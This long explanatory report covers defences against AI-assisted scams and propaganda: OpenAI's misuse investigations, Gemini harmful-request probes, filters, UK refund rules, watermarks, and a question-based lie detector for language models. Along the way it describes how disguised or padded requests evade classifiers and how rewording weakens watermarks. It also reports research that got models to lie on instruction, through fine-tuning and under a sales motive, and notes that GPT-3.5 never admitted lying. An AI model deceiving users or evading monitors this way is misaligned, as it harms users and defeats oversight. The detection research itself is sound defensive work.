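Many requests from scammers and propagandists look innocent. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes a "gray zone" of requests, such as translating a text, changing some code or creating a website, that could be part of a fraud or of ordinary work. The company's investigators therefore look for patterns across many requests and accounts.

Some of these patterns are working habits. One Korean-language group used its accounts in the same narrow periods of the day, each for a single technical task, which suggested a team dividing up a job. People who claimed to work for a Hong Kong consultancy wrote their instructions in the simplified characters used in mainland China, mostly during mainland office hours. Other clues come from outside the company. The email address behind one ChatGPT account had reportedly also been used to send phishing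 messages. Occasionally investigators are lucky. Somebody connected with the Date Bait romance scam gave their occupation as "scammer" when asking ChatGPT for tax advice.

Investigators also compare activity in ChatGPT with activity on social media. In June 2026, OpenAI described accounts on X that spread false stories about stolen ChatGPT data, and others that posted comments about American tariffs generated by ChatGPT. Accounts from both sets had quoted the same post by an unrelated user within a few hours of each other. OpenAI checked everyone else who had quoted it and found only accounts that looked fake, all created in late 2025 and with few or no followers. X appears to have suspended them independently, which supports OpenAI's judgement.

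Companies also pass each other leads. OpenAI's investigation of a Cambodian scam network, published in July 2026, began with a tip from WhatsApp. After banning the accounts, OpenAI sent its findings to other companies and the authorities. Sharing leads matters because operators increasingly use several models, so each provider sees only part of what they do. One Russian operation used ChatGPT to write instructions that seemed intended for other companies' video generators, and OpenAI could see the instructions but not any videos made from them. OpenAI was able to link another operation to people it had banned the year before only because Anthropic had exposed the operation and published the details.

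Between February 2024 and October 2025, OpenAI reported more than 40 networks, or about two a month. Nobody knows how many it missed, so its detection rate is unknown. A ban or refusal also doesn't necessarily end an operation. The Russian users who wrote the video instructions had come back after an earlier ban, and the Chinese campaign against Sanae Takaichi went ahead after ChatGPT refused to help plan it. The unwitting employees of the Russian front research centre in Latin America can also keep writing without ChatGPT.

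When an operator runs a private copy of an open-weight model, investigators have no requests to examine. They can still find the operator's posts or the victims' complaints, but they lose the instructions and internal reports that made many of OpenAI's cases detailed. Some operators still use hosted models. OpenAI could not explain why the Chinese groups it exposed in June had chosen an American model over the Chinese ones they could have run themselves.

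### Classifiers for harmful requests

People can't read every request a provider receives, so a program has to pick out the suspicious ones. A second language model can do this, but running one as capable as the model answering the requests could double the compute needed. A probe needs less compute because it is a small classifier that reads activations the answering model has to compute anyway.

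*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes how Google DeepMind built probes to recognise requests for help with cyberattacks. The researchers collected harmful and harmless requests, many of them labelled by security experts, and recorded the activations that each produced in Gemini 2.5 Flash. They then trained the probe until its scores separated harmful from harmless requests as well as possible. Unlike the probes for lies discussed later, it does not assess whether Gemini's answer is true.

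The simplest kind of probe gives every token a score and takes the average. This works badly on long inputs. Suppose a harmful request has 50 tokens that each score 10, and somebody places it in 900,000 tokens of harmless code that score 0. The average is then about 0.0006, which is practically the same as for the code alone. Taking the highest score instead avoids this problem, but among 900,000 harmless tokens, one will often score high by accident. One probe that worked this way caught every long attack but also flagged 44% of the harmless long inputs.

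As a compromise, the researchers chose a probe that moves a window of ten tokens along the text, calculates a weighted average inside each window and keeps the highest result. The table compares this probe with a simple averaging probe and with Gemini 2.5 Flash prompted to classify the text.

| Error | Averaging probe | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary short requests flagged | 1.05% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
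| Harmless security questions flagged | 11.4% | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| Harmless long inputs flagged | 0.5% | 1.2% | 0.7% |
| Short attacks missed | 13.7% | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Long attacks missed | 99.1% | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Attacks disguised as stories missed | 47.6% | 42.5% | 20.7% |

The selected probe costs less than a ten-thousandth as much to run as the language model. It can also classify the clear cases and pass the uncertain ones, less than a tenth of the total, to Gemini. Together they made fewer errors than Gemini alone, although the margins of error overlap. Google has since put probes based on this work into versions of Gemini that the public uses. Disguised attacks remain a serious weakness, and Kramár and colleagues acknowledge that their methods do little against an attacker who keeps adapting.

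Even a false-positive rate below 1% can produce mostly false alarms when nearly all requests are harmless. If one request in 10,000 is an attack, the selected probe would catch 91 of the 100 attacks in a million requests, but it would also flag about 7,000 ordinary requests. Only one alarm in 78 would be correct. The researchers therefore counted a false alarm on an ordinary request as ten times worse than a missed attack when they set the threshold.

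Looking at whole accounts helps, up to a point. If false alarms were independent, someone who sent 50 ordinary requests would have about a 1 in 36,000 chance of setting off the probe five or more times. But a computer security teacher asks the kind of question that the probe flags 6.7% of the time, and with 50 of those the chance rises to about 1 in 4. A rule based only on the number of alarms would therefore ban many teachers.

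Fraud is probably harder to recognise than a cyberattack, and Kramár and colleagues did not test their probes on it. Most models refused when Heiding and colleagues openly asked for phishing emails, but usually complied when the request did not mention the purpose. The researchers concluded that a good phishing email differs from a legitimate one only in the sender's intentions. A classifier can't detect an intention that the user hasn't stated. An operator with a private model would also have to install the classifier himself, which he has no reason to do.

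### Filters and warnings

Email filters check messages as they arrive, using evidence such as the sender's record, the links and the wording, so they work regardless of which model wrote a message, or whether any did. When email programs blocked the ordinary spam that Heiding and colleagues first tried, it was often because people had already reported the same text or links.

Scammers can use a language model to write a different email for every recipient, which makes reports of earlier emails less useful for detecting new ones. The sender's address and the linked site are better evidence, because a scammer has to pay to replace them.

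Filters could also use language models to judge the intent behind a message. *Devising and Detecting Phishing* (2023) gave several chatbots 20 emails each and found that they sometimes recognised malicious intent better than people did, though some chatbots did much worse than others. In a larger test in 2024, Heiding and colleagues found that models did better when asked whether an email was suspicious than when asked its purpose. When asked the first question, Claude 3.5 Sonnet flagged 353 of 363 phishing emails (97.25%) and none of 18 legitimate ones.

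Claude caught every email written by an expert or a language model, but missed ten of the ordinary phishing emails from online databases, catching only 81% of them. The researchers could not explain this. One possible reason is that their own tool wrote 301 of the 363 emails using the same set of instructions, so those emails may have shared features that real phishing lacks. Claude also saw the sender's address and often gave it as a reason for suspicion, so the test does not show that Claude could recognise phishing from the prose alone.

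The test included only 18 legitimate emails, so the absence of false alarms is compatible with a true false-positive rate of up to about 15%, which would make a filter unusable. In a smaller test, Mistral's model raised many false alarms when the researchers asked it to look for anything suspicious.

A filter that judges one message at a time can find little evidence of a romance scam, because the first hundred messages may be friendly conversation. Software on the phone can analyze more of the exchange. Google's Scam Detection for Android uses a small language model on the device to look for typical scam patterns in calls and text conversations, such as a supposed bank employee demanding an urgent transfer, and alerts the user during the conversation. Because the analysis runs on the phone, Google does not need to receive a recording or transcript. But scammers commonly move their targets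 from one app to another, as the Date Bait scammers did when they sent men to Telegram, and Scam Detection can't warn users in apps it doesn't cover.

### How well people recognise lies

If the filter fails, the recipient has to notice the deception, and people are poor at this. Bond and DePaulo (2006), in *Accuracy of Deception Judgments*, combined results from 206 research reports in which 24,483 people judged whether somebody was lying, without special aids or training. On average they were right 54% of the time, when guessing would have given 50%. They recognised 47% of the lies (the true-positive rate) and mistook 39% of the true statements for lies (the false-positive rate). They called more statements true than false, which is sensible in everyday life but helps scammers.

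These judgements were about human liars, and the judges usually had only the speaker's words, voice or face to go on. A person who gets a suspicious message can also call the bank or ask a friend. On the other hand, the judges knew they were looking for lies, while the volunteers who chatted with Gressel and colleagues' chatbot had not been warned.

Training people to notice phishing has had disappointing results. In *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, Ho, Mirian and colleagues (2025) sent ten simulated phishing emails over eight months to more than 19,500 employees of a Californian healthcare organisation. Trained employees fell for the emails only 1.7% less often than untrained ones. In the study by Heiding and colleagues, people most often gave the sender's address as their reason for suspicion. The address is a more useful clue than the writing, which a language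 model can easily improve.

Recipients can also ask a language model whether a message is a scam. OpenAI says that for every scam operation it disrupted in the months before its October 2025 report, it saw ChatGPT correctly identify the scam for at least one person who asked. The company doesn't say how often ChatGPT got such questions wrong. People also need some doubt before they think to ask, and romance scammers spend weeks building their victims' trust.

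### Checking claims

Fact-checkers ask whether a statement is true, whoever made it. They choose a claim specific enough to test and compare it with evidence from records, experts or earlier reporting. They learn very little from the style of the text. For example, a checker could not tell from the wording of DCWeekly's yacht story whether it was true, and had to find out who owned the yachts.

A language model can do some of this work, but not from its training data alone. A model trained before October 2025 might classify the statement that Sanae Takaichi is Japan's prime minister as false. It also needs to search for current evidence to check claims about yesterday's events, or to find out what a newly forged document should have looked like. The sources it finds must be reliable, and propagandists can publish false ones.

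A correct verdict may also fail to help readers. DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2024), in *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*, showed people political headlines with fact-checks by an early version of ChatGPT. ChatGPT identified 90% of the false headlines, but on average its verdicts did not make people significantly better at telling true headlines from false ones. People became less likely to believe true headlines that ChatGPT had wrongly called false, and more likely to believe false ones when its verdict was uncertain. Fact-checks written by humans did help. Newer models with access to search would probably make fewer errors, but an uncertain verdict on a false story could still make the story seem more credible.

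Fact-checking works best on public claims that many people will see. Professional fact-checkers will never hear about the invented engineer's oil rig, and the woman he is writing to may have no way of checking it. Some private claims are easier to check. OpenAI searched public sources and found no sign that the fake law firms in the False Witness scam had state bar licences or that their street addresses existed. A victim could have searched the same sources.

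Propaganda that relies on true statements, like the Chinese comic strips about electricity prices, can pass a lie detection test. Only an investigation of the accounts that posted the strips could reveal the deception.

### Holding payments and refunding victims

A bank can interrupt a scam after every other defence has failed. It can compare the name a customer typed with the name on the receiving account, show a warning, delay an unusual transfer or have an employee phone the customer. Staff who do this call it "breaking the spell", because a victim who trusts the scammer may argue with the bank. The receiving bank can look for and freeze mule accounts, which pass stolen money along.

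Since October 2024, banks and other payment firms in the United Kingdom have had a stronger reason to take these steps. They must refund most people whom scammers trick into sending a domestic bank transfer, up to £85,000 per claim, with the sending and receiving firms each paying half. A firm can refuse if the customer was seriously careless, and can deduct up to £100. Previously, some firms refunded victims voluntarily, but the receiving firm had little reason to check where the money came from.

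Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026), which the UK's Payment Systems Regulator commissioned, measured the rule's effect. "APP" stands for authorised push payment, a transfer that the victim approved. In the first year of the rule, the monthly value of these scams was about 21% lower than between April and December 2023, a fall of £73 million a year. The number of scam payments fell from around 40,000 a month to 35,000. Firms spent an estimated £44 million to £56 million more a year on prevention and administration, so the benefit exceeded the cost by £17 million to £29 million.

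The rule applied to every firm at once, so there was no comparison group to show what would have happened without it. Frontier Economics credits the rule because firms said in interviews that the prospect of paying refunds had led them to invest, and because fraud fell most at the firms that started with the most. The interviews are useful evidence, though firms may like to describe themselves as responsive to their regulator. The pattern across firms is weaker evidence, because unusually high figures tend to fall anyway.

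UK Finance (2026), the banks' trade association, instead found that APP fraud rose by 19% in 2025. It dates each scam by when the bank closed the claim, whereas Frontier Economics used the date the victim sent the money. UK Finance also includes business and international payments that the rule does not cover. Frontier Economics had to leave out scams that victims took more than six months to report, because some of those from the first year had yet to be reported. It says the two sets of figures agree when scams are dated the same way and investment scams are left out.

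The reported fall is therefore believable for scams that victims discover quickly, but nobody can yet say whether scams that take longer to discover declined. Victims of romance scams make 9.7 payments on average before they realise they have been scammed, according to UK Finance. These scams also involve the most conversation for a language model to write.

The share of victims' losses that firms refunded rose from 54% to 65%, including scams the rule doesn't cover. For scams it does cover, the Payment Systems Regulator (2026) puts the share at 88% over the first 18 months, or £316 million. The regulator sees no indication that expecting a refund has made people significantly less cautious. Most of the refunded money comes from the firms rather than the criminals, as sending firms recovered only 16% of the value of the claims they had to refund.

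The rule doesn't cover payments to cryptocurrency exchanges, or transfers between two accounts that the victim controls. Romance-baiting scammers often have victims buy cryptocurrency and then send it to a fake trading site, so the bank may see only a customer moving their own money. The bank can still warn the customer or delay the transfer, but it has less reason to if it won't have to pay for the loss. Some scammers may have switched to these payments because of the rule, which would make the fall in fraud look larger than it was.

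## Detecting text written by a machine

None of the defences described so far depends on whether a person or a language model wrote a message. Researchers and companies have developed two ways to find that out. A classifier looks for features typical of machine-written text. A watermark is a hidden pattern that a provider builds into the text as its model writes. Both can work well under good conditions. European law now requires providers to mark what their models write. But neither method can show whether a message is honest, because people and models can both write honest or deceptive text.

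### What classifiers pick up

A developer trains a classifier on texts by people and texts by language models until it can tell most of them apart. Any reader can see some of the differences. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) mentions that models often write "this isn't [X], it's [Y]" and use the word "quietly" surprisingly often.

Other differences are statistical. A language model calculates how likely each possible next word is and mostly picks likely ones, so the resulting text is rather predictable to a second model. Some detectors rely mainly on measuring this predictability. But people also write predictable text, especially if they have a small vocabulary or follow strict conventions.

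In *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, Jabarian and Imas (2025) tested three commercial detectors and an open-source one, RoBERTa. They took 1,992 passages that people had written before 2020, including news articles, extracts from novels, CVs and customer reviews, and had four language models each write a counterpart to every passage. The table shows the results when each detector flagged any text that scored at least 0.5.

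| Detector | Human texts flagged | Machine texts missed, depending on the model |
|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 0.0% | 1.3% to 2.7% |
| GPTZero | 0.7% | 0.3% to 2.9% |
| Originality.ai | 0.1% | 2.7% to 37.3% |
| RoBERTa | 95.0% | 0.5% to 1.8% |

RoBERTa, which was trained on GPT-2's output, flagged almost everything, so its low miss rate is worthless. Originality.ai missed more than a third of the texts by Claude Opus 4, but fewer than 5% when the researchers chose a separate threshold for each genre. They chose those thresholds using the same texts they tested the detectors on, so the results show each detector at its best. Someone checking new messages can set such thresholds only if they have similar messages whose origin they already know.

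Epoch AI, a research organisation, tested the same three commercial detectors. According to the news site The Decoder, the detectors missed at most 0.7% of ordinary machine-written text, but did worse when a model had imitated a particular author. Pangram and GPTZero flagged none of 495 passages that people had written before ChatGPT, while Originality.ai flagged 19. These are good results, although zero false alarms in 495 passages is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 0.6%.

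Detectors are less accurate on short texts. When Jabarian and Imas looked only at passages under 50 words, Pangram wrongly flagged up to 2.5% of the human texts, depending on the genre, and GPTZero up to 3.3%. GPTZero also missed up to 20% of the machine-written reviews. Originality.ai did not score some of the passages. Many messages in a romance scam are far shorter than 50 words.

Detectors have also wrongly flagged many people's second-language writing as AI-generated. *Who Wrote This?* (Schnell, 2026) describes a 2023 study in which Weixin Liang and colleagues ran seven detectors on 91 essays that non-native speakers had written for an English test. On average, the detectors flagged 61.3% of the essays, apparently because the English was plain, and 89 of the 91 were flagged by at least one detector. The average fell to 11.6% after the researchers used some AI assistance on the essays.

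Schnell cautions that this may not apply to current detectors, but it still applies to some. *Style as a Confound* (2026) reports tests of detectors on academic texts that non-native writers wrote between 2018 and 2022. Some detectors flagged less than 1% of the texts, while others flagged nearly all. Detectors based on the predictability of individual words had the highest false-positive rates.

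Most detectors were also trained on more English than text in other languages. *Unchecked or Falsely Accused?* (2026) reports that one popular free detector flagged 81.4% of human passages in Kazakh as machine-written. Its AUC was 0.292, which means it usually rated human text as more likely to be machine-written than text that was, and reversing its verdicts would have made it more accurate. Good results on English novels are therefore little reason to trust a detector with messages from an Indonesian dating scam.

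### How a watermark works

A watermark is a trace added to a model's text deliberately, unlike the accidental traces that a classifier relies on. *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (2023) describes a scheme in which a program uses a secret key and the preceding text to divide the vocabulary at random into a green list and a red list before the model chooses each word. The program then adds a fixed amount to the model's score for every green word. This makes green words somewhat likelier, but the model can still choose a red word if nothing else fits.

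Readers notice nothing, because a word that is green in one place may be red in another. But someone with the key can reconstruct each division and count the green words. If the green list always contains a share γ of the vocabulary, then about the same share of the words in an unmarked text should be green by chance. For a text of T words, of which G are green, the test statistic is

z = (G − γT) / √(Tγ(1−γ)).

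The top of the fraction is the number of green words beyond what chance would produce. The bottom is the standard deviation, which measures how much the count varies by chance. Suppose half the vocabulary is green (γ = 0.5) and 130 words in a text of 200 are green. Chance would produce about 100, so there are 30 more than expected. The standard deviation is √(200 × 0.5 × 0.5), or about 7.07, and z is 30 / 7.07 ≈ 4.2. A detector that raises an alarm when z exceeds 4 would flag this text. It would also flag about 3 in 100,000 texts without the watermark. Real systems count tokens rather than words, but the calculation is the same.

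The watermark is harder to detect in a short text. If 26 words in a 40-word message are green, the share is the same 65%, but z is only about 1.9. About one in 25 unmarked messages of that length would contain at least 26 green words.

A watermark also requires the model to have a choice of words. In Anthropic's example, a sentence about Isaac Newton's most famous work, *Principia*, has to continue with "Mathematica", and a watermark cannot change that word without making the sentence wrong. Short factual answers and computer code therefore carry weaker watermarks than essays or friendly conversation.

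The green-list scheme slightly changes how often a model uses each word. *Watermarks Without Verification* (Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday, 2026) describes a second family of watermarks that can avoid this by changing only the source of the randomness. Google's SynthID-Text has the model draw several candidate words in the usual way. The key and the preceding words determine a secret score for each candidate, and a knockout tournament selects the word, with the higher score winning each match. The detector recalculates the scores of the words in a text and tests whether their average is unusually high.

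Rewording a text makes both classifiers and watermarks less effective, though *On the Reliability of Watermarks for Large Language Models* reports that a watermark often remains detectable if the passage is long enough.

### Who marks text and who can check it

Google has used SynthID-Text in its Gemini products since 2024. Anthropic adopted a version of it for Claude models released from 2 August 2026 and has since extended it to many older ones. Users can't turn it off, and it applies worldwide. OpenAI uses its own watermark, textGrain. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change*, reports that OpenAI announced it on 5 October for eligible ChatGPT users in the European Union and would roll it out over the following weeks. Elsewhere, ChatGPT text is still unmarked by default, though businesses that use OpenAI's models in their own products can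 switch the watermark on.

In OpenAI's published tests, the detector, set to a false-positive rate of 1%, found the watermark in about 80% of psychology passages of 200 tokens (roughly 150 words) and in about 95% of those twice as long. It did substantially worse on mathematics.

Watermarking needs the provider's cooperation. Only whoever runs the model can add a watermark, because it has to go in while the model is generating the text, and only someone with access to the key can look for it. An operator who runs an open-weight model can leave the watermark out. OpenAI has decided to watermark text by default only in the EU, so the scam compounds in Cambodia and Myanmar that rely on ChatGPT will normally receive unmarked text.

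The recipient of a suspicious message cannot check it for a watermark either. According to Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content*, the company offers its text detector to regulators, police, journalists, fact-checkers, researchers and some businesses. OpenAI limits access to approved researchers and expert organisations because of the risk of errors. Each company's detector recognises only its own watermark, so a fact-checker who finds nothing with one still has to try the others. If none of them finds a watermark, the text could still have come from a model that doesn't add one. Nemecek and colleagues add that outsiders cannot check how reliable these detectors are, because no provider has published how it set its detection threshold.

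### What the law requires

Text watermarks have spread suddenly mainly because of Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, which has applied since 2 August 2026. Providers must mark generated content in a machine-readable form and make it detectable. Those whose systems were already on the market have until 2 December 2026 to start marking. About 190 organisations have signed a voluntary code on how to comply. The code requires different companies' detectors to work together from 2 February 2027, according to the marketing news site PPC Land.

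Article 50 also requires providers to design chatbots so that people know they are talking to a machine, unless this is obvious. Anyone who publishes AI-generated text to inform the public about matters of public interest must disclose that it is AI-generated, unless a person has reviewed it and somebody takes editorial responsibility. A provider's watermark does not satisfy the publisher's separate duty, as the law firm Barnes & Thornburg points out. Fines for breaking Article 50 can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to the Luxembourg business federation FEDIL.

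California's AI Transparency Act took effect on the same day as Article 50. It requires providers whose AI systems have more than a million monthly users to offer a free detection tool and include disclosures in generated content. But the news site TechInformed reports that these duties cover only images, video and audio, even when a provider's system also writes text. State lawmakers are already considering changes to the act. An older state law, in force since July 2019, prohibits using a bot to mislead people in California about its artificial identity in order to sell them something or influence their vote. An operator can comply by clearly disclosing that people are dealing with a bot.

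Fraudsters already break the law, so they have little reason to obey a disclosure rule. Such rules are more useful against companies, which authorities can find and fine. They may also help catch people who use those companies' models to deceive others, but only if the models mark their text and somebody checks for the mark. The exemption for reviewed articles leaves another gap, because propaganda outlets have editors who can review machine-written text.

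### Do labels help?

If detection worked, everything a model wrote could be labeled for readers. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2025) tested what such labels would do. The researchers showed each of 1,601 Americans a message written by a language model that argued for or against a public policy, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. They randomly told some participants that an expert AI model had written the message, told others that a human policy expert had, and told the rest nothing about its author.

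The messages shifted participants' views by nearly 10 percentage points on average. Almost 95% of the people who saw a label believed it, but the labels had no significant effect on how far they changed their minds, how accurate they thought the message was or whether they intended to share it. The AI label included the word "expert", which may have made it more reassuring than a plain label would be. Still, the result weakens the case that labels will protect people from machine-written propaganda.

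In *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated, even if true or human-made*, Altay and Gilardi (2024) found that people thought news headlines labelled "AI-generated" were less accurate and were less willing to share them. But the label reduced belief in true headlines as well as false ones, and its effect was only about a third as large as that of labelling a headline "false".

A label might matter more in a romance scam. Readers can consider an argument about college sports without caring who wrote it, but the invented engineer's messages work only if the recipient believes he is real. Neither experiment tested this. He could also easily explain the label by saying that he uses a chatbot because his English is poor, which is true of many honest people.

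### Honest people use models, and people lie without them

The engineer's excuse illustrates the main limit of detecting machine-written text. People use language models to translate, correct and improve what they sincerely want to say, and detectors often flag the result. In *Almost AI, Almost Human* (2025), a model made extremely minor edits to texts that people had written. ZeroGPT then flagged 32% of them, Pangram 43% and GPTZero 65%. In *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026), Pangram flagged between 64% and 80% of academic abstracts edited with AI assistance, and GPTZero flagged between 38% and 49%.

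These verdicts were right if the question is whether a model was used at all, but mostly wrong if it is whether a person wrote the text. Pangram and GPTZero now sometimes return a "mixed" verdict, which is more informative but less reliable. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) tested them on university application essays from before ChatGPT. GPTZero's false-positive rate was very low, but it rose about tenfold when the researchers also counted "mixed" verdicts and less confident ones.

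Watermarks have the same limit. When someone writes a letter in Polish and has Claude translate it into English, Claude chooses every English word, so the letter carries the watermark even though the sender composed it. Translation is also one of scammers' main uses of language models, so a watermark can't distinguish a migrant's honest letter to a landlord from a message sent to a victim by a worker in a scam compound.

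Even a perfect detector of machine-written text would do little to identify scams if honest people also often use models. Suppose that one email in 100 is a scam, and that models write 80% of scam emails and 40% of honest ones. An email flagged as machine-written would then have about a 2% chance of being a scam, compared with 1% for any email. The 80% and 40% are invented, but the detector would help even less if models wrote a larger share of honest emails.

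It would also be a mistake to trust a text because a person wrote it. The fake International Burke Institute and the Russian front research centre in Latin America relied mostly on articles by human writers, which a perfect detector could have correctly labelled as human-written. Scammers and propagandists worked without language models for a long time, and could do so again if machine-written text became a liability.

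Knowing that a machine wrote a text is more useful when the text matters only because of who wrote it. A restaurant review should come from someone who ate there, and a thousand comments on a government consultation should represent roughly a thousand people. Even then, machine-written text does not prove deception, because a real customer may have asked a chatbot to tidy up a genuine complaint.

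### Finding networks of accounts

Detection is most useful for examining many accounts together. If a platform already suspects a group of accounts, perhaps because they all appeared in the same week and post the same links, it can check whether they also post more machine-written text than ordinary accounts that discuss the same subject. This comparison accounts for the many honest users who also get help from a model.

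Combining posts also makes up for their short length. In the earlier example, a 40-word message with 26 green words had a z of only 1.9. Twenty such posts from suspected accounts would contain 800 words, 520 of them green, and the same formula gives z ≈ 8.5, far higher than chance would plausibly produce. If people had written half of the posts, the expected number of green words would fall to 460, but z would still be about 4.2. The posts have to differ from one another, because twenty copies of the same post provide no more evidence than one. The platform also has to choose the accounts before it looks at their scores, or it might select the ones that scored high by chance.

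A 2023 investigation suggests which parts of detection can rely on text and which on behaviour. In *Anatomy of an AI-powered malicious social botnet*, Yang and Menczer identified 1,140 Twitter accounts that apparently used ChatGPT to write posts. They first searched for posts containing telltale phrases such as "as an AI language model", then linked the accounts through the suspicious websites the accounts promoted. The accounts also replied to one another and shared one another's posts. The text classifiers of the time could not distinguish them from human accounts. Today's classifiers are better, but many posts are still very short, which makes them harder to classify.

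Even strong evidence that a group of accounts uses the same model does not prove that the group is fake. Members of a real tenants' association might all ask Claude to help them write to their city council. An investigator has to check whether the tenants exist to distinguish them from citizens invented by a contractor.

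## Detecting a model's lies by asking it questions

The black-box detector that Pacchiardi and colleagues proposed in 2023 is meant to catch lies, whereas classifiers and watermarks work the same way whether a text is true or false. The user asks the model unrelated yes-or-no questions, such as whether Venezuela is in Asia, and the detector estimates from the answers whether the model has just lied. The user doesn't need to know the true answer to the original question.

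### Making models lie on purpose

The researchers needed thousands of lies to train and test the detector. They started with more than 20,000 questions on subjects such as general knowledge, arithmetic, common sense and translation, and kept those that each model answered correctly when asked plainly. Then they got the models to answer the same questions falsely.

The simplest way to get a model to lie was to instruct it to. The researchers wrote 17 such instructions and tried them on GPT-3.5 and two small open-weight models, Alpaca and Vicuna. The models often lied, but not reliably. They lied much more often with nine longer prompts, which included examples of a speaker privately recalling the right answer and then saying something else aloud.

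Fine-tuned models could lie without being told to. The researchers trained several versions of GPT-3 and of Meta's LLaMA, mostly on short dialogues with two assistants, one that always told the truth and one that always lied. They could then get a true answer or a lie by naming the assistant that should answer. The models also lied in response to questions that were not in the training dialogues, so the training had probably taught them to answer falsely in general rather than just overwriting particular facts.

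The researchers also wrote 26 role-playing situations that gave the model a motive to lie but didn't tell it to. In one, GPT-3.5 plays a pet shop salesperson who has to meet a quota by selling a breed of dog prone to illness, and a buyer asks about the breed's health. Each situation had a matching version without the motive. GPT-3.5 sometimes told the truth even when it had a motive to lie, so the researchers generated new replies until they got a clear lie. These situations resemble fraud more closely than false answers about capital cities do.

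Ordinary questioning did not reveal that GPT-3.5 was lying. The researchers tried changing the subject, telling it that it could stop lying, and discussing whether lying is wrong. Afterwards it often answered the original question correctly, but it never admitted having lied. Somebody who didn't know the truth would have seen only two conflicting answers, which GPT-3.5 could often reasonably explain.

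### From 48 answers to a probability

The detector works in five steps:

1. Take the conversation up to and including the suspected lie.
2. Add one of 48 fixed questions and record whether the model answers yes or no.
3. Delete that question and its answer, so that the conversation again ends with the suspected lie.
4. Repeat this until all 48 questions have an answer.
5. Put the answers into a logistic regression, a standard formula that converts them into a probability that the model lied.

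Resetting the conversation keeps one answer from influencing the next. Of the 48 questions, 24 relate to lying, 10 are about facts, and 14 are ambiguous, meaningless or impossible to answer. The researchers wrote them without testing which would work best.

The formula is

p = 1/(1 + e^−(b + w·x)).

Here x lists the answers, with 1 for yes and 0 for no, and w lists one weight for each question. The term w·x multiplies each answer by its weight and adds up the results. The constant b is the starting value before the weighted answers are added. The rest of the formula converts the total into a probability, so that a total of 0 becomes 0.5.

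The table applies the formula to three conversations, using only three questions. The weights are invented, and so is b, which is −0.5.

| Question | Invented weight | First conversation (lie) | Second conversation (honest) | Third conversation (lie) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is it ever wrong to lie? | −2.0 | No (0) | Yes (1) | Yes (1) |
| Is Venezuela located in Asia? | 1.5 | Yes (1) | No (0) | No (0) |
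| A question in a made-up language | 1.0 | Yes (1) | No (0) | Yes (1) |
| Total, including b | | 2.0 | −2.5 | −1.5 |
| Probability of a lie | | 0.88 | 0.08 | 0.18 |

In the first conversation, the total is −0.5 + 1.5 + 1.0 = 2.0, so the score is 1/(1 + e^−2), or about 0.88. The model has also lied in the third, but it answers the first two questions as an honest model would, so the detector would miss the lie at most thresholds. With 48 questions, a lying model has to match an honest one on many more answers to get such a low score.

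Pacchiardi and colleagues calculated the detector's weights from GPT-3.5's answers after 1,280 lies and 1,280 honest statements, using 70% of these examples for fitting and the rest for testing. They kept the same weights in every later test, so the detector was trained only on GPT-3.5 following instructions to lie or be honest.

A question can be useful even if the model rarely admits to lying. In the blog post *I don’t find the lie detection results that surprising*, Jan Brauner, who wrote most of the paper, gives an example from one set of questions. When asked whether its previous statement was accurate, the model answered yes 73% of the time after a lie and 95% after an honest answer. A yes is weak evidence of honesty, but a no was more than five times as common after a lie (27% against 5%). The detector combines many such differences.

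### How well it worked

The table shows the AUC when the detector used only yes-or-no answers.

| Test | AUC |
|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 told to lie, on kinds of questions not used in training | Above 0.99 |
| GPT-3.5 told to lie about one topic only | 0.98 |
| GPT-3.5 in role-played situations such as sales | 0.76 |
| GPT-3.5 agreeing with a user's wrong suggestion | 0.42 |
| GPT-3.5 misled by examples whose answer was always "A" | 0.69 |
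| Alpaca and Vicuna told to lie | 0.88 and 0.80 |
| Four fine-tuned versions of GPT-3 | 0.94 to 1.00 |
| Nine fine-tuned versions of LLaMA | 0.46 to 1.00 |

The results for fine-tuned models surprised the researchers. The prompts for these models contained no instruction to lie, so the detector could not have been reacting to one. It scored at least 0.87 on seven of the nine LLaMA versions. On the version where it scored lowest, it did no better than guessing, although that version differed from the other small LLaMA models only in its training settings and possibly the length of its training dialogues.

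The 0.98 for lies about a single topic is less impressive than it looks, because GPT-3.5 did not confine its wrong answers to that topic. It wrongly answered 72% of the questions on the chosen topic and 27% of the others, compared with 9% when told to be honest. An operator who wants a model to lie about one politician and be accurate about everything else would need a model that lies more selectively, which might also be harder to detect.

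The score of 0.76 for the role-played situations is much better than guessing, but a detector with that score would miss many lies or raise many false alarms in practice. The estimate also comes from only 26 situations.

The detector failed, with an AUC of 0.42, when GPT-3.5 agreed with a user who had suggested a wrong answer. This test used only about ten questions from each of six collections, so the score is compatible with guessing. An appendix to the paper lists 0.42 for the test with misleading examples and 0.69 for this one, apparently because somebody swapped the labels.

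### Using probabilities instead of answers

A yes-or-no answer doesn't show how close the model came to giving the other answer. Suppose a model gives "yes" a probability of 5% and "no" 95% after an honest statement, but 45% and 55% after a lie. The likelier answer is "no" both times, so the basic detector gets the same input. An improved version uses the difference between the natural logarithms of the two probabilities, which is about −2.9 after the honest statement and −0.2 after the lie.

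This raised the AUC from 0.42 to 0.74 for agreement with a wrong suggestion, and from 0.69 to 0.77 for the misleading examples. The researchers also built separate detectors from each type of question. Each cell in this table gives the AUC with yes-or-no answers, then the AUC with probabilities.

| Test | Questions about lying | Factual questions | Ambiguous or meaningless questions |
|---|---|---|---|
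| Lies about one topic | 0.99 → 1.00 | 0.68 → 0.71 | 0.55 → 0.99 |
| Role-played situations | 0.71 → 0.85 | 0.53 → 0.64 | 0.62 → 0.81 |
| Agreement with a wrong suggestion | 0.46 → 0.73 | 0.44 → 0.77 | 0.57 → 0.53 |
| Other models told to lie | 0.82 → 0.91 | 0.70 → 0.77 | 0.78 → 0.75 |
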